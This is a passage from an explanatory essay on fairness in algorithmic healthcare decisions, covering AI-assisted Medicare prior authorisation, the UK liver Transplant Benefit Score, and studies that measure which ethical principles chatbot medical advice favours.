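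The study can't separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorisation in general, since no state used human reviewers alone. It also can't show whether the missing care was wasteful. If 1,000 injections were planned, of which 700 would do nothing and 300 would relieve pain, a 15% fall would mean 150 fewer injections. All 150 could come from the useless 700, but if the paperwork put off patients regardless of need, about 105 would be useless and 45 helpful.

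### Is refusing low-value care fair to everyone who pays?

The best defence of WISeR appeals to justice. Taxpayers and Medicare members share the bill, so a pointless injection for one person takes money from everyone else. It also exposes the patient to needless risk. This argument seems right when a claim is fraudulent or a treatment helps nobody, and a patient's wish for the treatment doesn't give other people a duty to pay for it. Refusing to pay isn't hard paternalism, even if officials say it protects patients, because nobody forbids the treatment. The effect may be much the same, however, for patients who can't afford to pay for it themselves.

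The argument is weaker for treatments that help some people. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, says that the targeted procedures are all considered low-value but that some patients might benefit. "Low-value" describes an average, just as 17 days did for Rosa. In the example where 45 people lose a helpful injection, if we invent a price of $600 per injection, the total saving is $90,000, or $2,000 for each of those 45 people. Some people who pay for Medicare would value a few months without severe back pain at more than $2,000, and others at less. Medical evidence can improve the estimate of 45, but somebody still has to decide what the relief is worth.

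It also matters who gets the savings. WISeR's contractors take a share, and a Medicare Advantage insurer that ends a rehabilitation stay early keeps the money unless it lowers premiums or improves benefits. An appeal to fairness towards everyone who pays is unconvincing if most of the savings go to shareholders. The WISeR pilot may also miss much of the waste. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* finds that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the targeted services, and that their cost has grown largely because prices have risen, which refusing back injections does not address.

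### What would make a refusal legitimate

People who disagree about what back pain relief is worth could still accept a refusal if the payer reached it fairly. This idea has a large literature, discussed under designs for shared resources. For these tools, a fair process would require at least open criteria, individual review and a workable appeal.

Open criteria would let a doctor see, before sending a request, what a patient must show to get approval. The American College of Physicians asks for transparency and evidence-based care in *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025). Publishing the criteria would make it easier for dishonest doctors to claim falsely that a patient meets them. But audits of the underlying records can catch some of these claims, and a patient can't dispute a rule she has never seen. An estimate such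 as Rosa's 17 days should also come with the spread of stays it is based on, so that her doctor can explain why she is more like the patient who needed 31.

Individual review means that a clinician looks at the patient's own case and is free to overrule the software. A clinician's signature is poor evidence that this happened. A lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. As better evidence, a payer could publish how often its reviewers approve more or less care than the tool recommends. It should never discipline staff for the number of days they approve.

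An appeal helps only if it is decided in time. Lokken stayed in care only because his family could pay for it. Coverage for someone already in rehabilitation should therefore continue until an independent reviewer has decided, at least when the treating doctor objects to the end date. The payer would cover some unnecessary days, but could limit the cost by ensuring a decision within two or three days. Because so few people appeal, someone should also review a random sample of unchallenged denials and reopen similar cases when they find mistakes.

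These protections do little for Denise. She never asked for a nurse and was never refused one, so she has no decision to appeal against. She may not know that the programme exists. Her hospital could find the mistake only by comparing how sick patients are above and below the cut-off.

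## The UK liver transplant score: need, utility and benefit

British patients who need a liver cannot buy one, and there are too few donor livers for everyone on the waiting list. In 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, had 781 people on its liver transplant list. Since March 2018 it has used a statistical algorithm called the Transplant Benefit Score to decide who gets the first offer of many donor livers. The score's goal is public, so patients and doctors have been able to argue about whether it is the right one.

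### From a donor to a name on the list

Before 2018, each liver went to the transplant centre for the area where the donor had died, and doctors there chose a recipient mainly by need. The National Liver Offering Scheme created a single national list for livers from donors who died of brain injuries, about half of the total. When a donor dies because their heart stops, the nearest centre still gets the first offer and its doctors choose the patient. These livers are about twice as likely to fail as those from donors who died of brain injuries.

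The UK scheme combines the benefit score with urgency, random selection and waiting time. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) gives some patients priority over anyone with a score. Livers from adult donors go first to people whose own liver has suddenly failed, then to patients with a rare childhood liver cancer and to those who need certain other organs at the same time. A computer then randomly assigns about one in ten of the remaining livers to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, who may be severely unwell without being close to death. Waiting time counts for this group but not for most other patients.

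The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025, *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*). One statistical model predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant, and a second predicts how long the patient would live with the particular liver on offer. Each model adds up the patient's chances of being alive on each day over five years, or 1,826 days. Someone who is certain to survive the first year and has a 50% chance of being alive on each day of the next four years has an expected survival of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 years. The score is the second prediction minus the first, so it changes with every donor.

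The NHS considered need, utility and benefit, the same three goals as in the intensive care example. The British Liver Trust, a charity, uses three invented patients to show that a different person would be chosen under each goal.

| Patient | Expected days without a transplant | Expected days with this liver | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 90 | 900 | 810 |
| Priya | 1,200 | 1,750 | 550 |
| Moira | 300 | 1,600 | 1,300 |

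Owen ranks first by need, Priya by utility and Moira by benefit. Most national schemes rank patients by need, which is easy to understand. Benefit seems a sensible compromise between need and utility, but it depends on two uncertain predictions instead of one.

The choice is harder than the table suggests because a patient who misses out on one liver may get the next, unlike a patient competing for the last intensive care bed. If another suitable liver will arrive in two months, giving the first to Owen and the second to Moira could save both. If Moira went first, Owen might not survive the wait. The score ranks patients for one liver at a time, so it can't take this into account.

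### How the NHS chose benefit

In 2013 a working group set out to find the allocation rule that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the test in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They built the two survival models from national records, then used a separate group of patients to simulate three ways of allocating livers. Giving livers to patients with the largest difference between predicted survival with and without a transplant worked better than giving them to those with the shortest predicted survival without a transplant or the longest predicted survival after one.

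Before the simulation could compare the rules, the working group had to decide what counted as success. Survival measured from the day a patient joins the list is a good choice, and *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* also describes this policy. If the NHS counted survival only from the day of surgery, a scheme that gave livers to the healthiest patients could look excellent while the others died waiting. But neither measure includes how long patients wait or how ill they feel while waiting, and these became the main complaints.

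### Why older patients score higher

In 2024 researchers published a modelling study of patients assessed at the liver transplant unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the transplant list. The researchers combined these patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic data and calculated what the score's models would predict.

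| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Difference | 712 days | 1,336 days |

The study's median scores were 706 for the younger patients and 1,317 for the older ones. They differ slightly from the last row because subtracting two medians doesn't give the median difference. By either measure, the older patients' predicted benefit is nearly twice as large.

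Predicted survival without a transplant accounts for 598 of the 624 days in that gap. Predicted survival after surgery is nearly the same in both groups, partly because the count stops at 1,826 days. This limit also prevents a typical younger patient from catching up, because even a guaranteed five years of life after surgery would raise her score only to 1,826 − 861 = 965.

The two age groups were, however, equally ill by the usual measure of severity. The UKELD score, which uses four blood measurements to predict the risk of death without a transplant, had a median of 56 in both. The study found that older patients could get a benefit score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the normal minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

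Some of the 598 days is probably real, because an older person is less likely to survive an infection or a major bleed. But some may come from how the NHS collected the data, and the Edinburgh researchers warn of biases in waiting-list records. A model of survival without a transplant is built from the records of people on the list, and follow-up for that purpose ends when a person receives a transplant. If doctors used to find livers quickly for the sickest young patients, the records would contain few deaths among young people on the list. The model could then overestimate how well young people survive without a transplant, because the ones in danger had received one. Statisticians can correct for this only if the records show what made the doctors hurry.

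### What five years leave out

The score's developers chose a five-year limit because they had little longer-term data, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups. The groups argue that the limit makes the score underestimate the benefit to younger people. It clearly does, but a modest extension of the limit might not change who comes first.

Suppose George is 62 and Leila is 32, and that each would live as long without a transplant as the typical patient in their age group, 0.7 years for George and 2.4 years for Leila. With a transplant, George would live for 12 years and Leila for 30. (These last two figures are invented.)

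| Years counted | George's gain | Leila's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 9.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 15 | 11.3 years | 12.6 years |
| No limit | 11.3 years | 27.6 years |

George would still rank above Leila if the limit were doubled to ten years. She overtakes him only if the score counts nearly 14 years, and predictions that far ahead are unreliable because they are based on patients treated with older drugs and surgical methods.

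*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* uses American data over a longer period and estimates that a transplant adds 4.9 years of life at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69 and 3.7 years from 70. On these figures, most older patients gain about as much as younger ones, not twice as much. The method also counts survival only for a fixed period, so it leaves out some of the later decades that a young patient might gain. It compares people who had transplants with people who did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

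Removing the limit would also be a value judgment. It would favour Leila over George even if she could safely wait two years and he would die within months. The best defence of a short limit is that Leila has time to get another liver and George doesn't, but this depends on her getting one. If new patients like George keep joining the list above her, she may have to wait until she is as close to death as they are.

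### Fewer deaths and longer waits

Allen and colleagues found that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients lived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after surgery didn't get worse. The working group wanted these results, but they don't show that the benefit score was responsible, because the NHS began sharing livers nationally at the same time. A national list ranked by need might also have reduced deaths.

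The longer record is less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, completed in October 2025, compares adults who joined the list before and after the change. Before the change, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, or roughly 58 to 115 of the about 960 adults who join each year. The scheme may have spared about 40 people in the best year, but there was no improvement in the worst.

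The proportion of patients who got a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list has varied from 59% to 74%, and was 61% for those who joined in 2023/24. The pandemic and changes in the supply of livers also affect these figures, so a bad year doesn't prove that the score failed. Survival one year after surgery has not changed significantly, which is reassuring about safety but doesn't test the score's five-year predictions.

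Even if the scheme saves lives, younger patients may be right that it makes them wait longer. Suppose 50 older and 50 younger patients join a list, and 60 livers are available immediately. Without a transplant, 40% of the older patients and 10% of the younger patients would die within a year.

| | Livers shared equally | Older patients first |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants, older and younger | 30 and 30 | 50 and 10 |
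| Deaths among older patients | 8 | 0 |
| Deaths among younger patients | 2 | 4 |
| Younger patients still waiting after a year | 18 | 36 |

Putting older patients first cuts total deaths from 10 to 4, but it doubles deaths among younger patients and the number still waiting. An official who looks only at total deaths will see a success, while a doctor who treats mostly younger patients will see results get worse.

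Something similar seems to have happened in Britain, though the numbers above are invented and much more extreme. After 2018, livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups. In 2023 agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. Someone who wants every patient to have the same chance of surviving the wait may see the shift as fairer, but someone who thinks equally ill people should wait equally long will not.

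### Living on the list

Survival figures also don't measure what waiting is like. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that damages the bile ducts and often begins when people are building careers or families. One patient quoted in the joint statement waited more than three years, became too ill to work and spent the days napping on a sofa: "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned to die by suicide if life on the list got any worse.

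The statement, published in April 2025, asked NHS Blood and Transplant to publish the calculation and have it peer-reviewed, reconsider the weight given to age, look beyond five years and include quality of life. It gathered 103 signatures in a week. Testimonies like these identify a harm that the score doesn't measure, though they can't show how common it is.

Under the existing rules, poor quality of life can already be a reason for a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026), its policy on who may join the list, lets some patients qualify because of intractable itching or repeated infections of the bile ducts. But when patients with chronic liver disease are ranked by the benefit score, a miserable day on the list is given the same weight as a healthy one.

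Including quality of life could narrow the age gap without extending the time limit. Suppose, at any age, a day spent waiting is worth 0.4 of a healthy day and a day after a transplant is worth 0.9. With the Edinburgh predictions, the typical older patient's gain is 1,599 × 0.9 − 263 × 0.4, or about 1,334 healthy days. The typical younger patient's gain is 1,573 × 0.9 − 861 × 0.4, or about 1,071. The older patient's lead falls from 88% to 25% because, without a transplant, the younger patient would spend much more of the five years feeling ill.

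This approach could be unfair to disabled people. If a patient has a disability that a new liver won't change, each day after the transplant might count as only 0.6 of a day, and the patient would drop down the list for a reason unrelated to liver disease. The score could avoid this by counting only symptoms that a transplant would relieve. The NHS would also need a reliable way to measure those symptoms, because patients who know that worse symptoms move them up the list have a strong reason to exaggerate.

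### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant spent about a year reviewing the scheme. It surveyed patients through the British Liver Trust and presented draft recommendations to patients, families and charities at two online meetings in September 2025. According to *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response to the draft, the new score would be based on need and would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. It would not use age as an "unadjusted variable". Patients could appeal against their priority, and there would be a tool for calculating scores.

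Moving from benefit to need might by itself do very little for younger patients. In the Edinburgh figures, the two age groups have almost the same predicted survival after a transplant, so the benefit score already separates them mostly by need. If the NHS measured need by the existing prediction of survival without a transplant, George would still come first, with a predicted 263 days to Leila's 861. If it used UKELD, typical patients of the two ages would both score 56. The recommendation about age therefore matters more to younger patients than the choice between need and benefit.

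If older patients do die sooner than younger ones with the same UKELD, ignoring age altogether would mean more of them die waiting, as in the example where equal sharing led to ten deaths instead of four. The word "unadjusted" leaves room for a compromise, such as limiting how much age can add to a score. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, has taken the simpler approach. It has used a severity score based on three blood tests since 2006, according to *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*. The Edinburgh study found that neither its own programme nor the American one favoured older patients.

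An appeals process and a score calculator would help patients even if the ranking stayed the same. PSC Support says patients are anxious and frustrated because they can't understand or query their priority. A patient who could see her score might discover that her hospital had entered an old blood result. Because the benefit score changes with each donor, a calculator for the current system would have to show a range or assume a typical liver. A score based only on the patient's need would be much easier to explain.

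As with insurers' criteria, openness could also encourage gaming. Doctors can change some inputs by their own decisions, such as whether a patient is in hospital. That factor was a significant predictor when NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in 2022, but it set the factor to zero in May 2023. A public score should preferably rely on facts that are hard to manipulate, such as laboratory results. Publishing the formula would still be worthwhile, because doctors at large centres can learn how a secret one behaves while patients can't. (Open reasons and appeals also form part of "accountability for reasonableness", a standard discussed under designs for shared resources.)

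Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced in December 2025 that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the Edinburgh study, and Lisa Mumford, NHS Blood and Transplant's head of transplant statistics, would lead its implementation. The organisation's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) shows that its statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have. In July 2026 its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still described the benefit score as the method in use, and the organisation does not seem to have announced a date for replacing it.

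Testing a new formula before using it is sensible, since an error could kill patients. But PSC Support complains that changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years, and it wants local centres to keep their power to allocate some livers until a new system has been shown to be fair. Some of its members have depended on that power. NHS Blood and Transplant can move faster in other cases. On 2 December 2026, after criticism from doctors and families, it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026).

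### Predicting who will drink or skip medicine

A more accurate score might also predict what patients will do after surgery. A new liver can fail because the patient stops taking the drugs that prevent rejection or returns to heavy drinking. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues imagine two patients who each have twice the average chance of rejecting the liver and differ only in the cause. Patient N's risk comes from the immune system, and Patient B's comes from a tendency not to take medication. They ask why a score that may count N's risk should not also count B's.

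One answer is that B has not done anything wrong yet. Someone who dies for lack of a liver never gets the chance to take the tablets. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to hold patients responsible for future behaviour, but argue that using the prediction doesn't depend on blaming them, because a wasted liver is an equal loss to the next person on the list whatever the reason. They also point out that doctors already use predictions of behaviour when they prescribe opioids or assess psychiatric patients. But those decisions are partly meant to protect the patient, and being refused an opioid is much less likely to kill someone than being refused a liver.

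Their argument about blame seems right, but N and B also differ because a hospital may be able to reduce B's risk with reminders, simpler prescriptions or treatment for depression. If the NHS lowers B's priority because earlier patients who got no such help did badly, it attributes a fault in its own service to B. A score should therefore use only the risk that remains after the hospital has offered B help.

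The NHS already makes such predictions about drinking when it decides who may join the list, but not when it ranks the patients on it. Under the 2026 listing policy, specialists should consider how long the patient has been sober, past relapses, family history and social support. No single factor rules a patient out, and the policy states that the evidence for single predictors is weak and that most people who drink after a transplant do so without harm. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, by contrast, call a return to drinking the strongest available predictor of death after a transplant. Both statements can be true if a minority who drink heavily account for most of the deaths.

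Using the same prediction in the score could be less harsh than using it to refuse a place on the list. Suppose that 20 of every 100 transplant candidates with alcohol-related disease would return to heavy drinking. A test correctly flags 14 of them and wrongly flags 16 of the other 80. More than half of the 30 people flagged would not have returned to heavy drinking, and refusing to list them would take away their whole chance of a transplant. If heavy drinking shortened expected survival by 300 days within the five-year limit, a score would instead take 14/30 × 300, or 140 days, off each flagged patient's total. Most very ill patients would remain near the top. But if the NHS used the prediction at both stages, patients who had already passed a strict assessment would then lose priority because of the same risk.

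The score may already reflect some behaviour by accident. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues note that one of its inputs, hepatitis C infection, is associated with injecting drugs and alcohol use. The model could therefore lower a patient's score because others with the same infection have injected drugs or used alcohol, even if that patient has never done either.

They also surveyed 172 British adults online. Most thought that liver allocation should take account of predictions that a patient would take medication (78.6%) or drink less (76.5%). Far fewer wanted it to consider future crime (24.7%) or contribution to society (21.2%). Participants were also randomly divided into two groups. In one, 69.8% accepted lower priority for a patient like B, while in the other 91.9% accepted lower priority based on a medical prediction. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues conclude that the public seems to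 support using behavioural predictions, which is a fair reading of this small sample. But the 22-point gap suggests that some people see a moral difference where the researchers do not. Majority support would also be a poor justification for using these predictions if it came from a low opinion of people who drink.

Much can depend on these judgments in severe alcohol-related hepatitis, which can kill more than 80% of patients within 28 days. It often appears while patients are still drinking heavily, so they have no time to prove that they can stay sober. Britain used to refuse them transplants, although other European countries and the United States allowed some. A pilot in the listing policy now accepts a few patients whom specialists think unlikely to relapse.

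The pilot's exclusions include inadequate social support, which may be no more under a patient's control than an immune reaction. The same policy says that children should not suffer for family circumstances beyond their control. Read literally, the pilot's criteria would also exclude anyone who has ever had a major depressive episode lasting 15 days, even decades ago. This rule is far too broad to justify refusing someone who will probably die within a month without a transplant. The pilot's monitoring committee will review why hospitals turn patients down, so it should be able to see how often this rule is the reason.

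## Chatbots as medical advisers: which values their recommendations favour

A young woman is in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. Her weight has been stable since she arrived, but she refuses nutritional supplements and has not eaten any more over the past 24 hours. Her doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47% of clinicians stressed her autonomy and 53% the duty to prevent imminent harm. Answers from fourteen large language models ranged from forcing the tube on her to respecting her refusal or watching and waiting, and some raised the risk of legal liability.

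Part of the disagreement may be about her capacity. Anorexia can distort how a person weighs decisions about food. A doctor who thinks it has distorted her judgment would see tube feeding as soft paternalism, while one who thinks she is competent would see it as hard paternalism. But doctors who agreed about her capacity could still disagree about tube feeding.

Someone who asks a chatbot such a question gets one of these answers, usually with no sign that another chatbot would have given the opposite one. The NHS publishes the goal of its liver score, but no chatbot comes with a published list of how much each value counts, so researchers have to infer this from its recommendations. Goldberg's paper proposes putting this information on a label (see the next section). Isaac Kohane led the paper as part of a project on responsible AI in health care, which is described in the University of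 Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

### Fifty cases that divide doctors

The most detailed attempt to measure these priorities is VALUEPRISM, which consists of 50 dilemmas and a statistical method. In *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) applied it to 12 models and 25 American physicians. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from dilemmas in the ethics literature. Software removed drafts too similar to earlier ones, and GPT-5.2 criticised and revised the rest.

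Physicians had time to review 110 of the 287 drafts that got through this process, and they rejected 60. Some of the rejected cases depended on medical evidence more than on values. In others, the patient's capacity or a relative's legal authority settled the matter, or the choice was contrived. The physicians edited 24 of the 50 cases they kept, often heavily.

This selection left only cases where doctors can reasonably disagree. A model that often recommends acting against the patient's wishes in these cases would therefore not necessarily recommend forcing a blood transfusion on a competent adult who has refused it.

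Every case offers two options, each tagged as promoting, violating or being neutral towards each of the four principles. In one psychiatric emergency, the options are to hold a patient involuntarily or to discharge them. The involuntary hold is tagged as promoting beneficence and nonmaleficence but violating autonomy and justice. Every case must involve at least two principles, and neither option may be better on all of them.

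The physicians chose an option in each case without seeing the tags. The models did the same, ten times per case, in January 2026. The prompt instructed each model to act as an experienced physician and recommend one of the two options. Explanations could be any length, and a second model then extracted the recommendation from each response.

### From choices to weights

If an adviser keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, even when the other option is better for the patient's health, autonomy probably matters a lot to that adviser. Chandak and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. Let *p* be the share of answers that choose the first option. Let *A* be that option's autonomy tag minus the second option's, counting "promotes" as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "violates" as −1, and define *B*, *N* and *J* in the same way for beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. The formula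 is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *aA* + *bB* + *nN* + *jJ*,

where *a*, *b*, *n* and *j* are the weights to be found. The left side is the logit, or log-odds, which is 0 when the adviser picks each option equally often.

Two invented cases that involve only autonomy and beneficence show how this works. In the first, a patient refuses treatment. Respecting the refusal promotes autonomy and treating promotes beneficence, so *A* is 1 and *B* is −1. An adviser respects the refusal 60% of the time, so *a* − *b* = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. In the second case, staff would have to restrain the patient, so treating also violates autonomy and *A* rises to 2. The adviser now respects the refusal 77% of the time, so 2*a* − *b* = ln(0.77/0.23) ≈ 1.2. Subtracting the first equation from this one gives *a* ≈ 0.8, and so *b* ≈ 0.4. With 50 real cases, no set of weights matches every answer exactly, so a computer finds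 the set that fits best.

Chandak and colleagues then convert the weights into percentage shares, which they call a value profile. They divide each weight by 0.262, chosen because it worked best on simulated decision-makers, take the exponential of each result and scale the results to add up to 100%. The adviser in the example gets 82% for autonomy and 18% for beneficence, although its autonomy weight is only twice its beneficence weight. An adviser with the same priorities but more predictable choices might have weights of 1.6 and 0.8, and would get 95% for autonomy.

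A 6% share for autonomy therefore doesn't mean that autonomy made up 6% of the reasoning. The conversion also makes a very consistent adviser look more one-sided than a hesitant one with the same priorities, and the language models were very consistent.

### Consistent models and divided physicians

The physicians often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.244, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of their votes.

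Each model, by contrast, nearly always gave the same recommendation when asked about the same case again. GPT-5.2 was typical, giving the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 80% of cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. They also stayed consistent when Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to pick an option, and about 99% of the answers still recommended one.

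The researchers also gave three models reworded versions of the cases. Rewording changed fewer than 9% of the answers, compared with 3% when they repeated the original wording. Reversing a detail that bore on one of the values, for example by saying that the patient preferred treatment B instead of treatment A, changed 23%. Chandak and colleagues take this as evidence that the models respond to values more than to wording, which seems right, but about three-quarters of the answers stayed the same after such a reversal. The 23% figure covers all four principles, so it doesn't show how often a model changes its advice when only the patient's wishes change. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) addresses that question more directly, and it belongs with the discussion of designs for individual care.

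A separate audit found similar consistency. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 very short cases, three times each, and asked for a yes or no answer. All three answers matched in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence of consistency because the researchers used a setting that reduces random variation. Different models agreed less often, in 79% of comparisons, and at least one model disagreed with the others in 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered.

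Consistency is less clearly a fault. Nobody asked the physicians about the same case ten times, and an individual doctor might well have been consistent too. Chandak and colleagues say the models lack distributional pluralism, a match between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of views among physicians. A model could achieve this by tossing a weighted coin. If 60% of doctors favoured the hold, it would recommend the hold to 60% of patients and discharge to the rest. Two patients in the same situation would then get opposite advice for no reason either could accept.

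### How little autonomy counts

The table shows the profiles of the physicians as a group and of the 12 models, ordered by distance from the physicians. A distance of 0 means two profiles are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common.

| Adviser | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | – |
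| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.016 |
| Mistral Large | 22.1% | 32.7% | 21.1% | 24.1% | 0.043 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.9% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 25.6% | 0.094 |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17.3% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 39.7% | 0.095 |
| GLM 4.6 | 11.1% | 51.9% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 0.108 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19.1% | 66.5% | 6.3% | 8.1% | 0.109 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 0.128 |
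| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 0.149 |
| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 0.176 |

Individual physicians also differed a great deal from one another. One had a share of 81% for autonomy, and another had 17%. Chandak and colleagues therefore count a model as an outlier only if it is farther from the group than 95% of individual physicians are, a distance of 0.147. Eight models are within this range and four are outside it. All four outliers have low shares for autonomy, from 6.1% to 12.8%. Kimi K2 is only just an outlier, and it was not one in an earlier version of the study with 20 physicians.

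The test can make models look better on autonomy than they are, because the distance combines all four principles. All 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than the physicians did as a group. Six gave it a smaller share than any of the 25 physicians did, and two of those six, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM 4.6, still pass. For someone who mainly wants a chatbot to take patients' wishes seriously, the autonomy column is useful alongside the distance.

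The physicians' answers are not a standard of correctness either. Chandak and colleagues did not put the cases to patients, who might have given autonomy more or less weight than the physicians did. But the cases do state what the patient or the patient's representative wants, so the low shares can't be due to the models lacking that information.

The harm from a low share depends on who reads the recommendation. A patient at home can ignore a chatbot that recommends treatment she doesn't want. A doctor deciding whether to hold a psychiatric patient has the power to act on the advice, and the patient may never learn that a chatbot contributed to the decision.

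### One adviser for everyone

Chandak and colleagues worry most about a single model becoming the usual source of advice. Suppose 60% of doctors would hold the patient in the psychiatric case and 40% would not. Two doctors chosen at random would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a second opinion is worth getting. Asking the same chatbot again will almost always produce the same recommendation. If 10,000 people in similar situations rely on it, nearly all will get that recommendation, which could easily be the one most doctors reject.

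Because doctors' values vary, patients need luck to get a doctor who shares theirs, and many can't easily see another one. The variety is valuable mostly because it gives patients a chance to discover that a different choice is reasonable. A chatbot could offer this without varying its recommendation, by explaining the case for the other option.

The models already present the range of reasonable views to a considerable extent, a practice called Overton pluralism. Chandak and colleagues used another language model to label which principles each sentence of an answer discussed. On average, the answers mentioned 86% of the relevant values, counting both sides of the dilemma equally, before settling on one option. The answers may have said more about the side they recommended, and two reviewers judged the labels justified for only about 86% of sentences. The result is still encouraging, though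 less so for patients who read only the last line of an answer.

Patients could also ask a second chatbot. The value profiles of the 12 models varied about as much as those of the physicians, which suggests that a different model would often bring different priorities. Their actual recommendations, however, were more alike. Any two models made the same choice in 60% to 92% of cases, depending on the pair, while any two physicians did so in 38% to 82%. Part of this gap may come from the method, which took each model's most common answer out of ten but only one answer from each physician, who may sometimes have clicked carelessly. Even so, another doctor seems more likely than another chatbot to offer a different view. (Panels of several models come up under designs for shared resources.)

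A widely used model could also affect what a health system spends. Doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment are the strongest predictor of regional differences in American health spending, according to research cited by Chandak and colleagues. Because those beliefs vary between doctors, restraint in one clinic offsets some of the excess in another. If most doctors consulted a model whose recommendations favoured intervention over watchful waiting, costs could rise everywhere at once, although nobody has measured this effect.

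### Justice first in rare diseases

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, August 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases about patients with rare diseases and came to a very different ranking. Several researchers, including Chandak and Kohane, worked on both studies.

One case describes a 35-year-old woman with an inherited disorder that makes her legs stiff and causes frequent falls. She asks for an experimental gene therapy that has helped a few patients but made nearly as many irreversibly worse. Her neurologist and an ethics committee accept that she understands the risks. The choice between giving her the therapy and continuing supportive care sets autonomy against nonmaleficence.

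For each principle, Zhao and colleagues measured how often a model chose the option representing it when that option was available. Justice had the highest rate in every model, at 57% to 70%. When autonomy and beneficence conflicted directly, the models consistently favoured autonomy. In VALUEPRISM, by contrast, 11 of the 12 models gave beneficence more weight than autonomy, and justice came first in only three.

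The models were mostly different, but the cases probably explain much more of the contrast. Rare-disease treatments can cost more than $2 million a dose, and trials have few places, so in many of the cases a committee must decide how to share money or places among patients. A committee made the decision in 59.6% of the cases that named a decision-maker, and the published counts for three GPT models imply that it did so in about 91% of those that involved justice. Choosing the fair-share option may therefore show only that the models can identify an allocation committee's purpose.

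Suppose an adviser chooses the justice option 70% of the time when a committee decides and 20% of the time otherwise. If committees decide 91% of the justice cases, the adviser chooses justice 65.5% of the time overall, which would fall well within the range that Zhao and colleagues found. If committees decide only 20% of them, the same adviser chooses justice 30% of the time, and justice would probably come last.

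Zhao and colleagues' own analysis supports this explanation. The models' choices were much more strongly associated with the type of decision-maker than with the patient's age or the identity of the model. Among the GPT models, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. For example, a model that chose autonomy in 30% of committee cases would choose it in 71% of individual cases. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias and fear that models will reinforce the power of those who already have it. That could happen, but the pattern is partly desirable, because a competent patient's wishes should count for more in a decision about her own body than in one about a hospital's budget.

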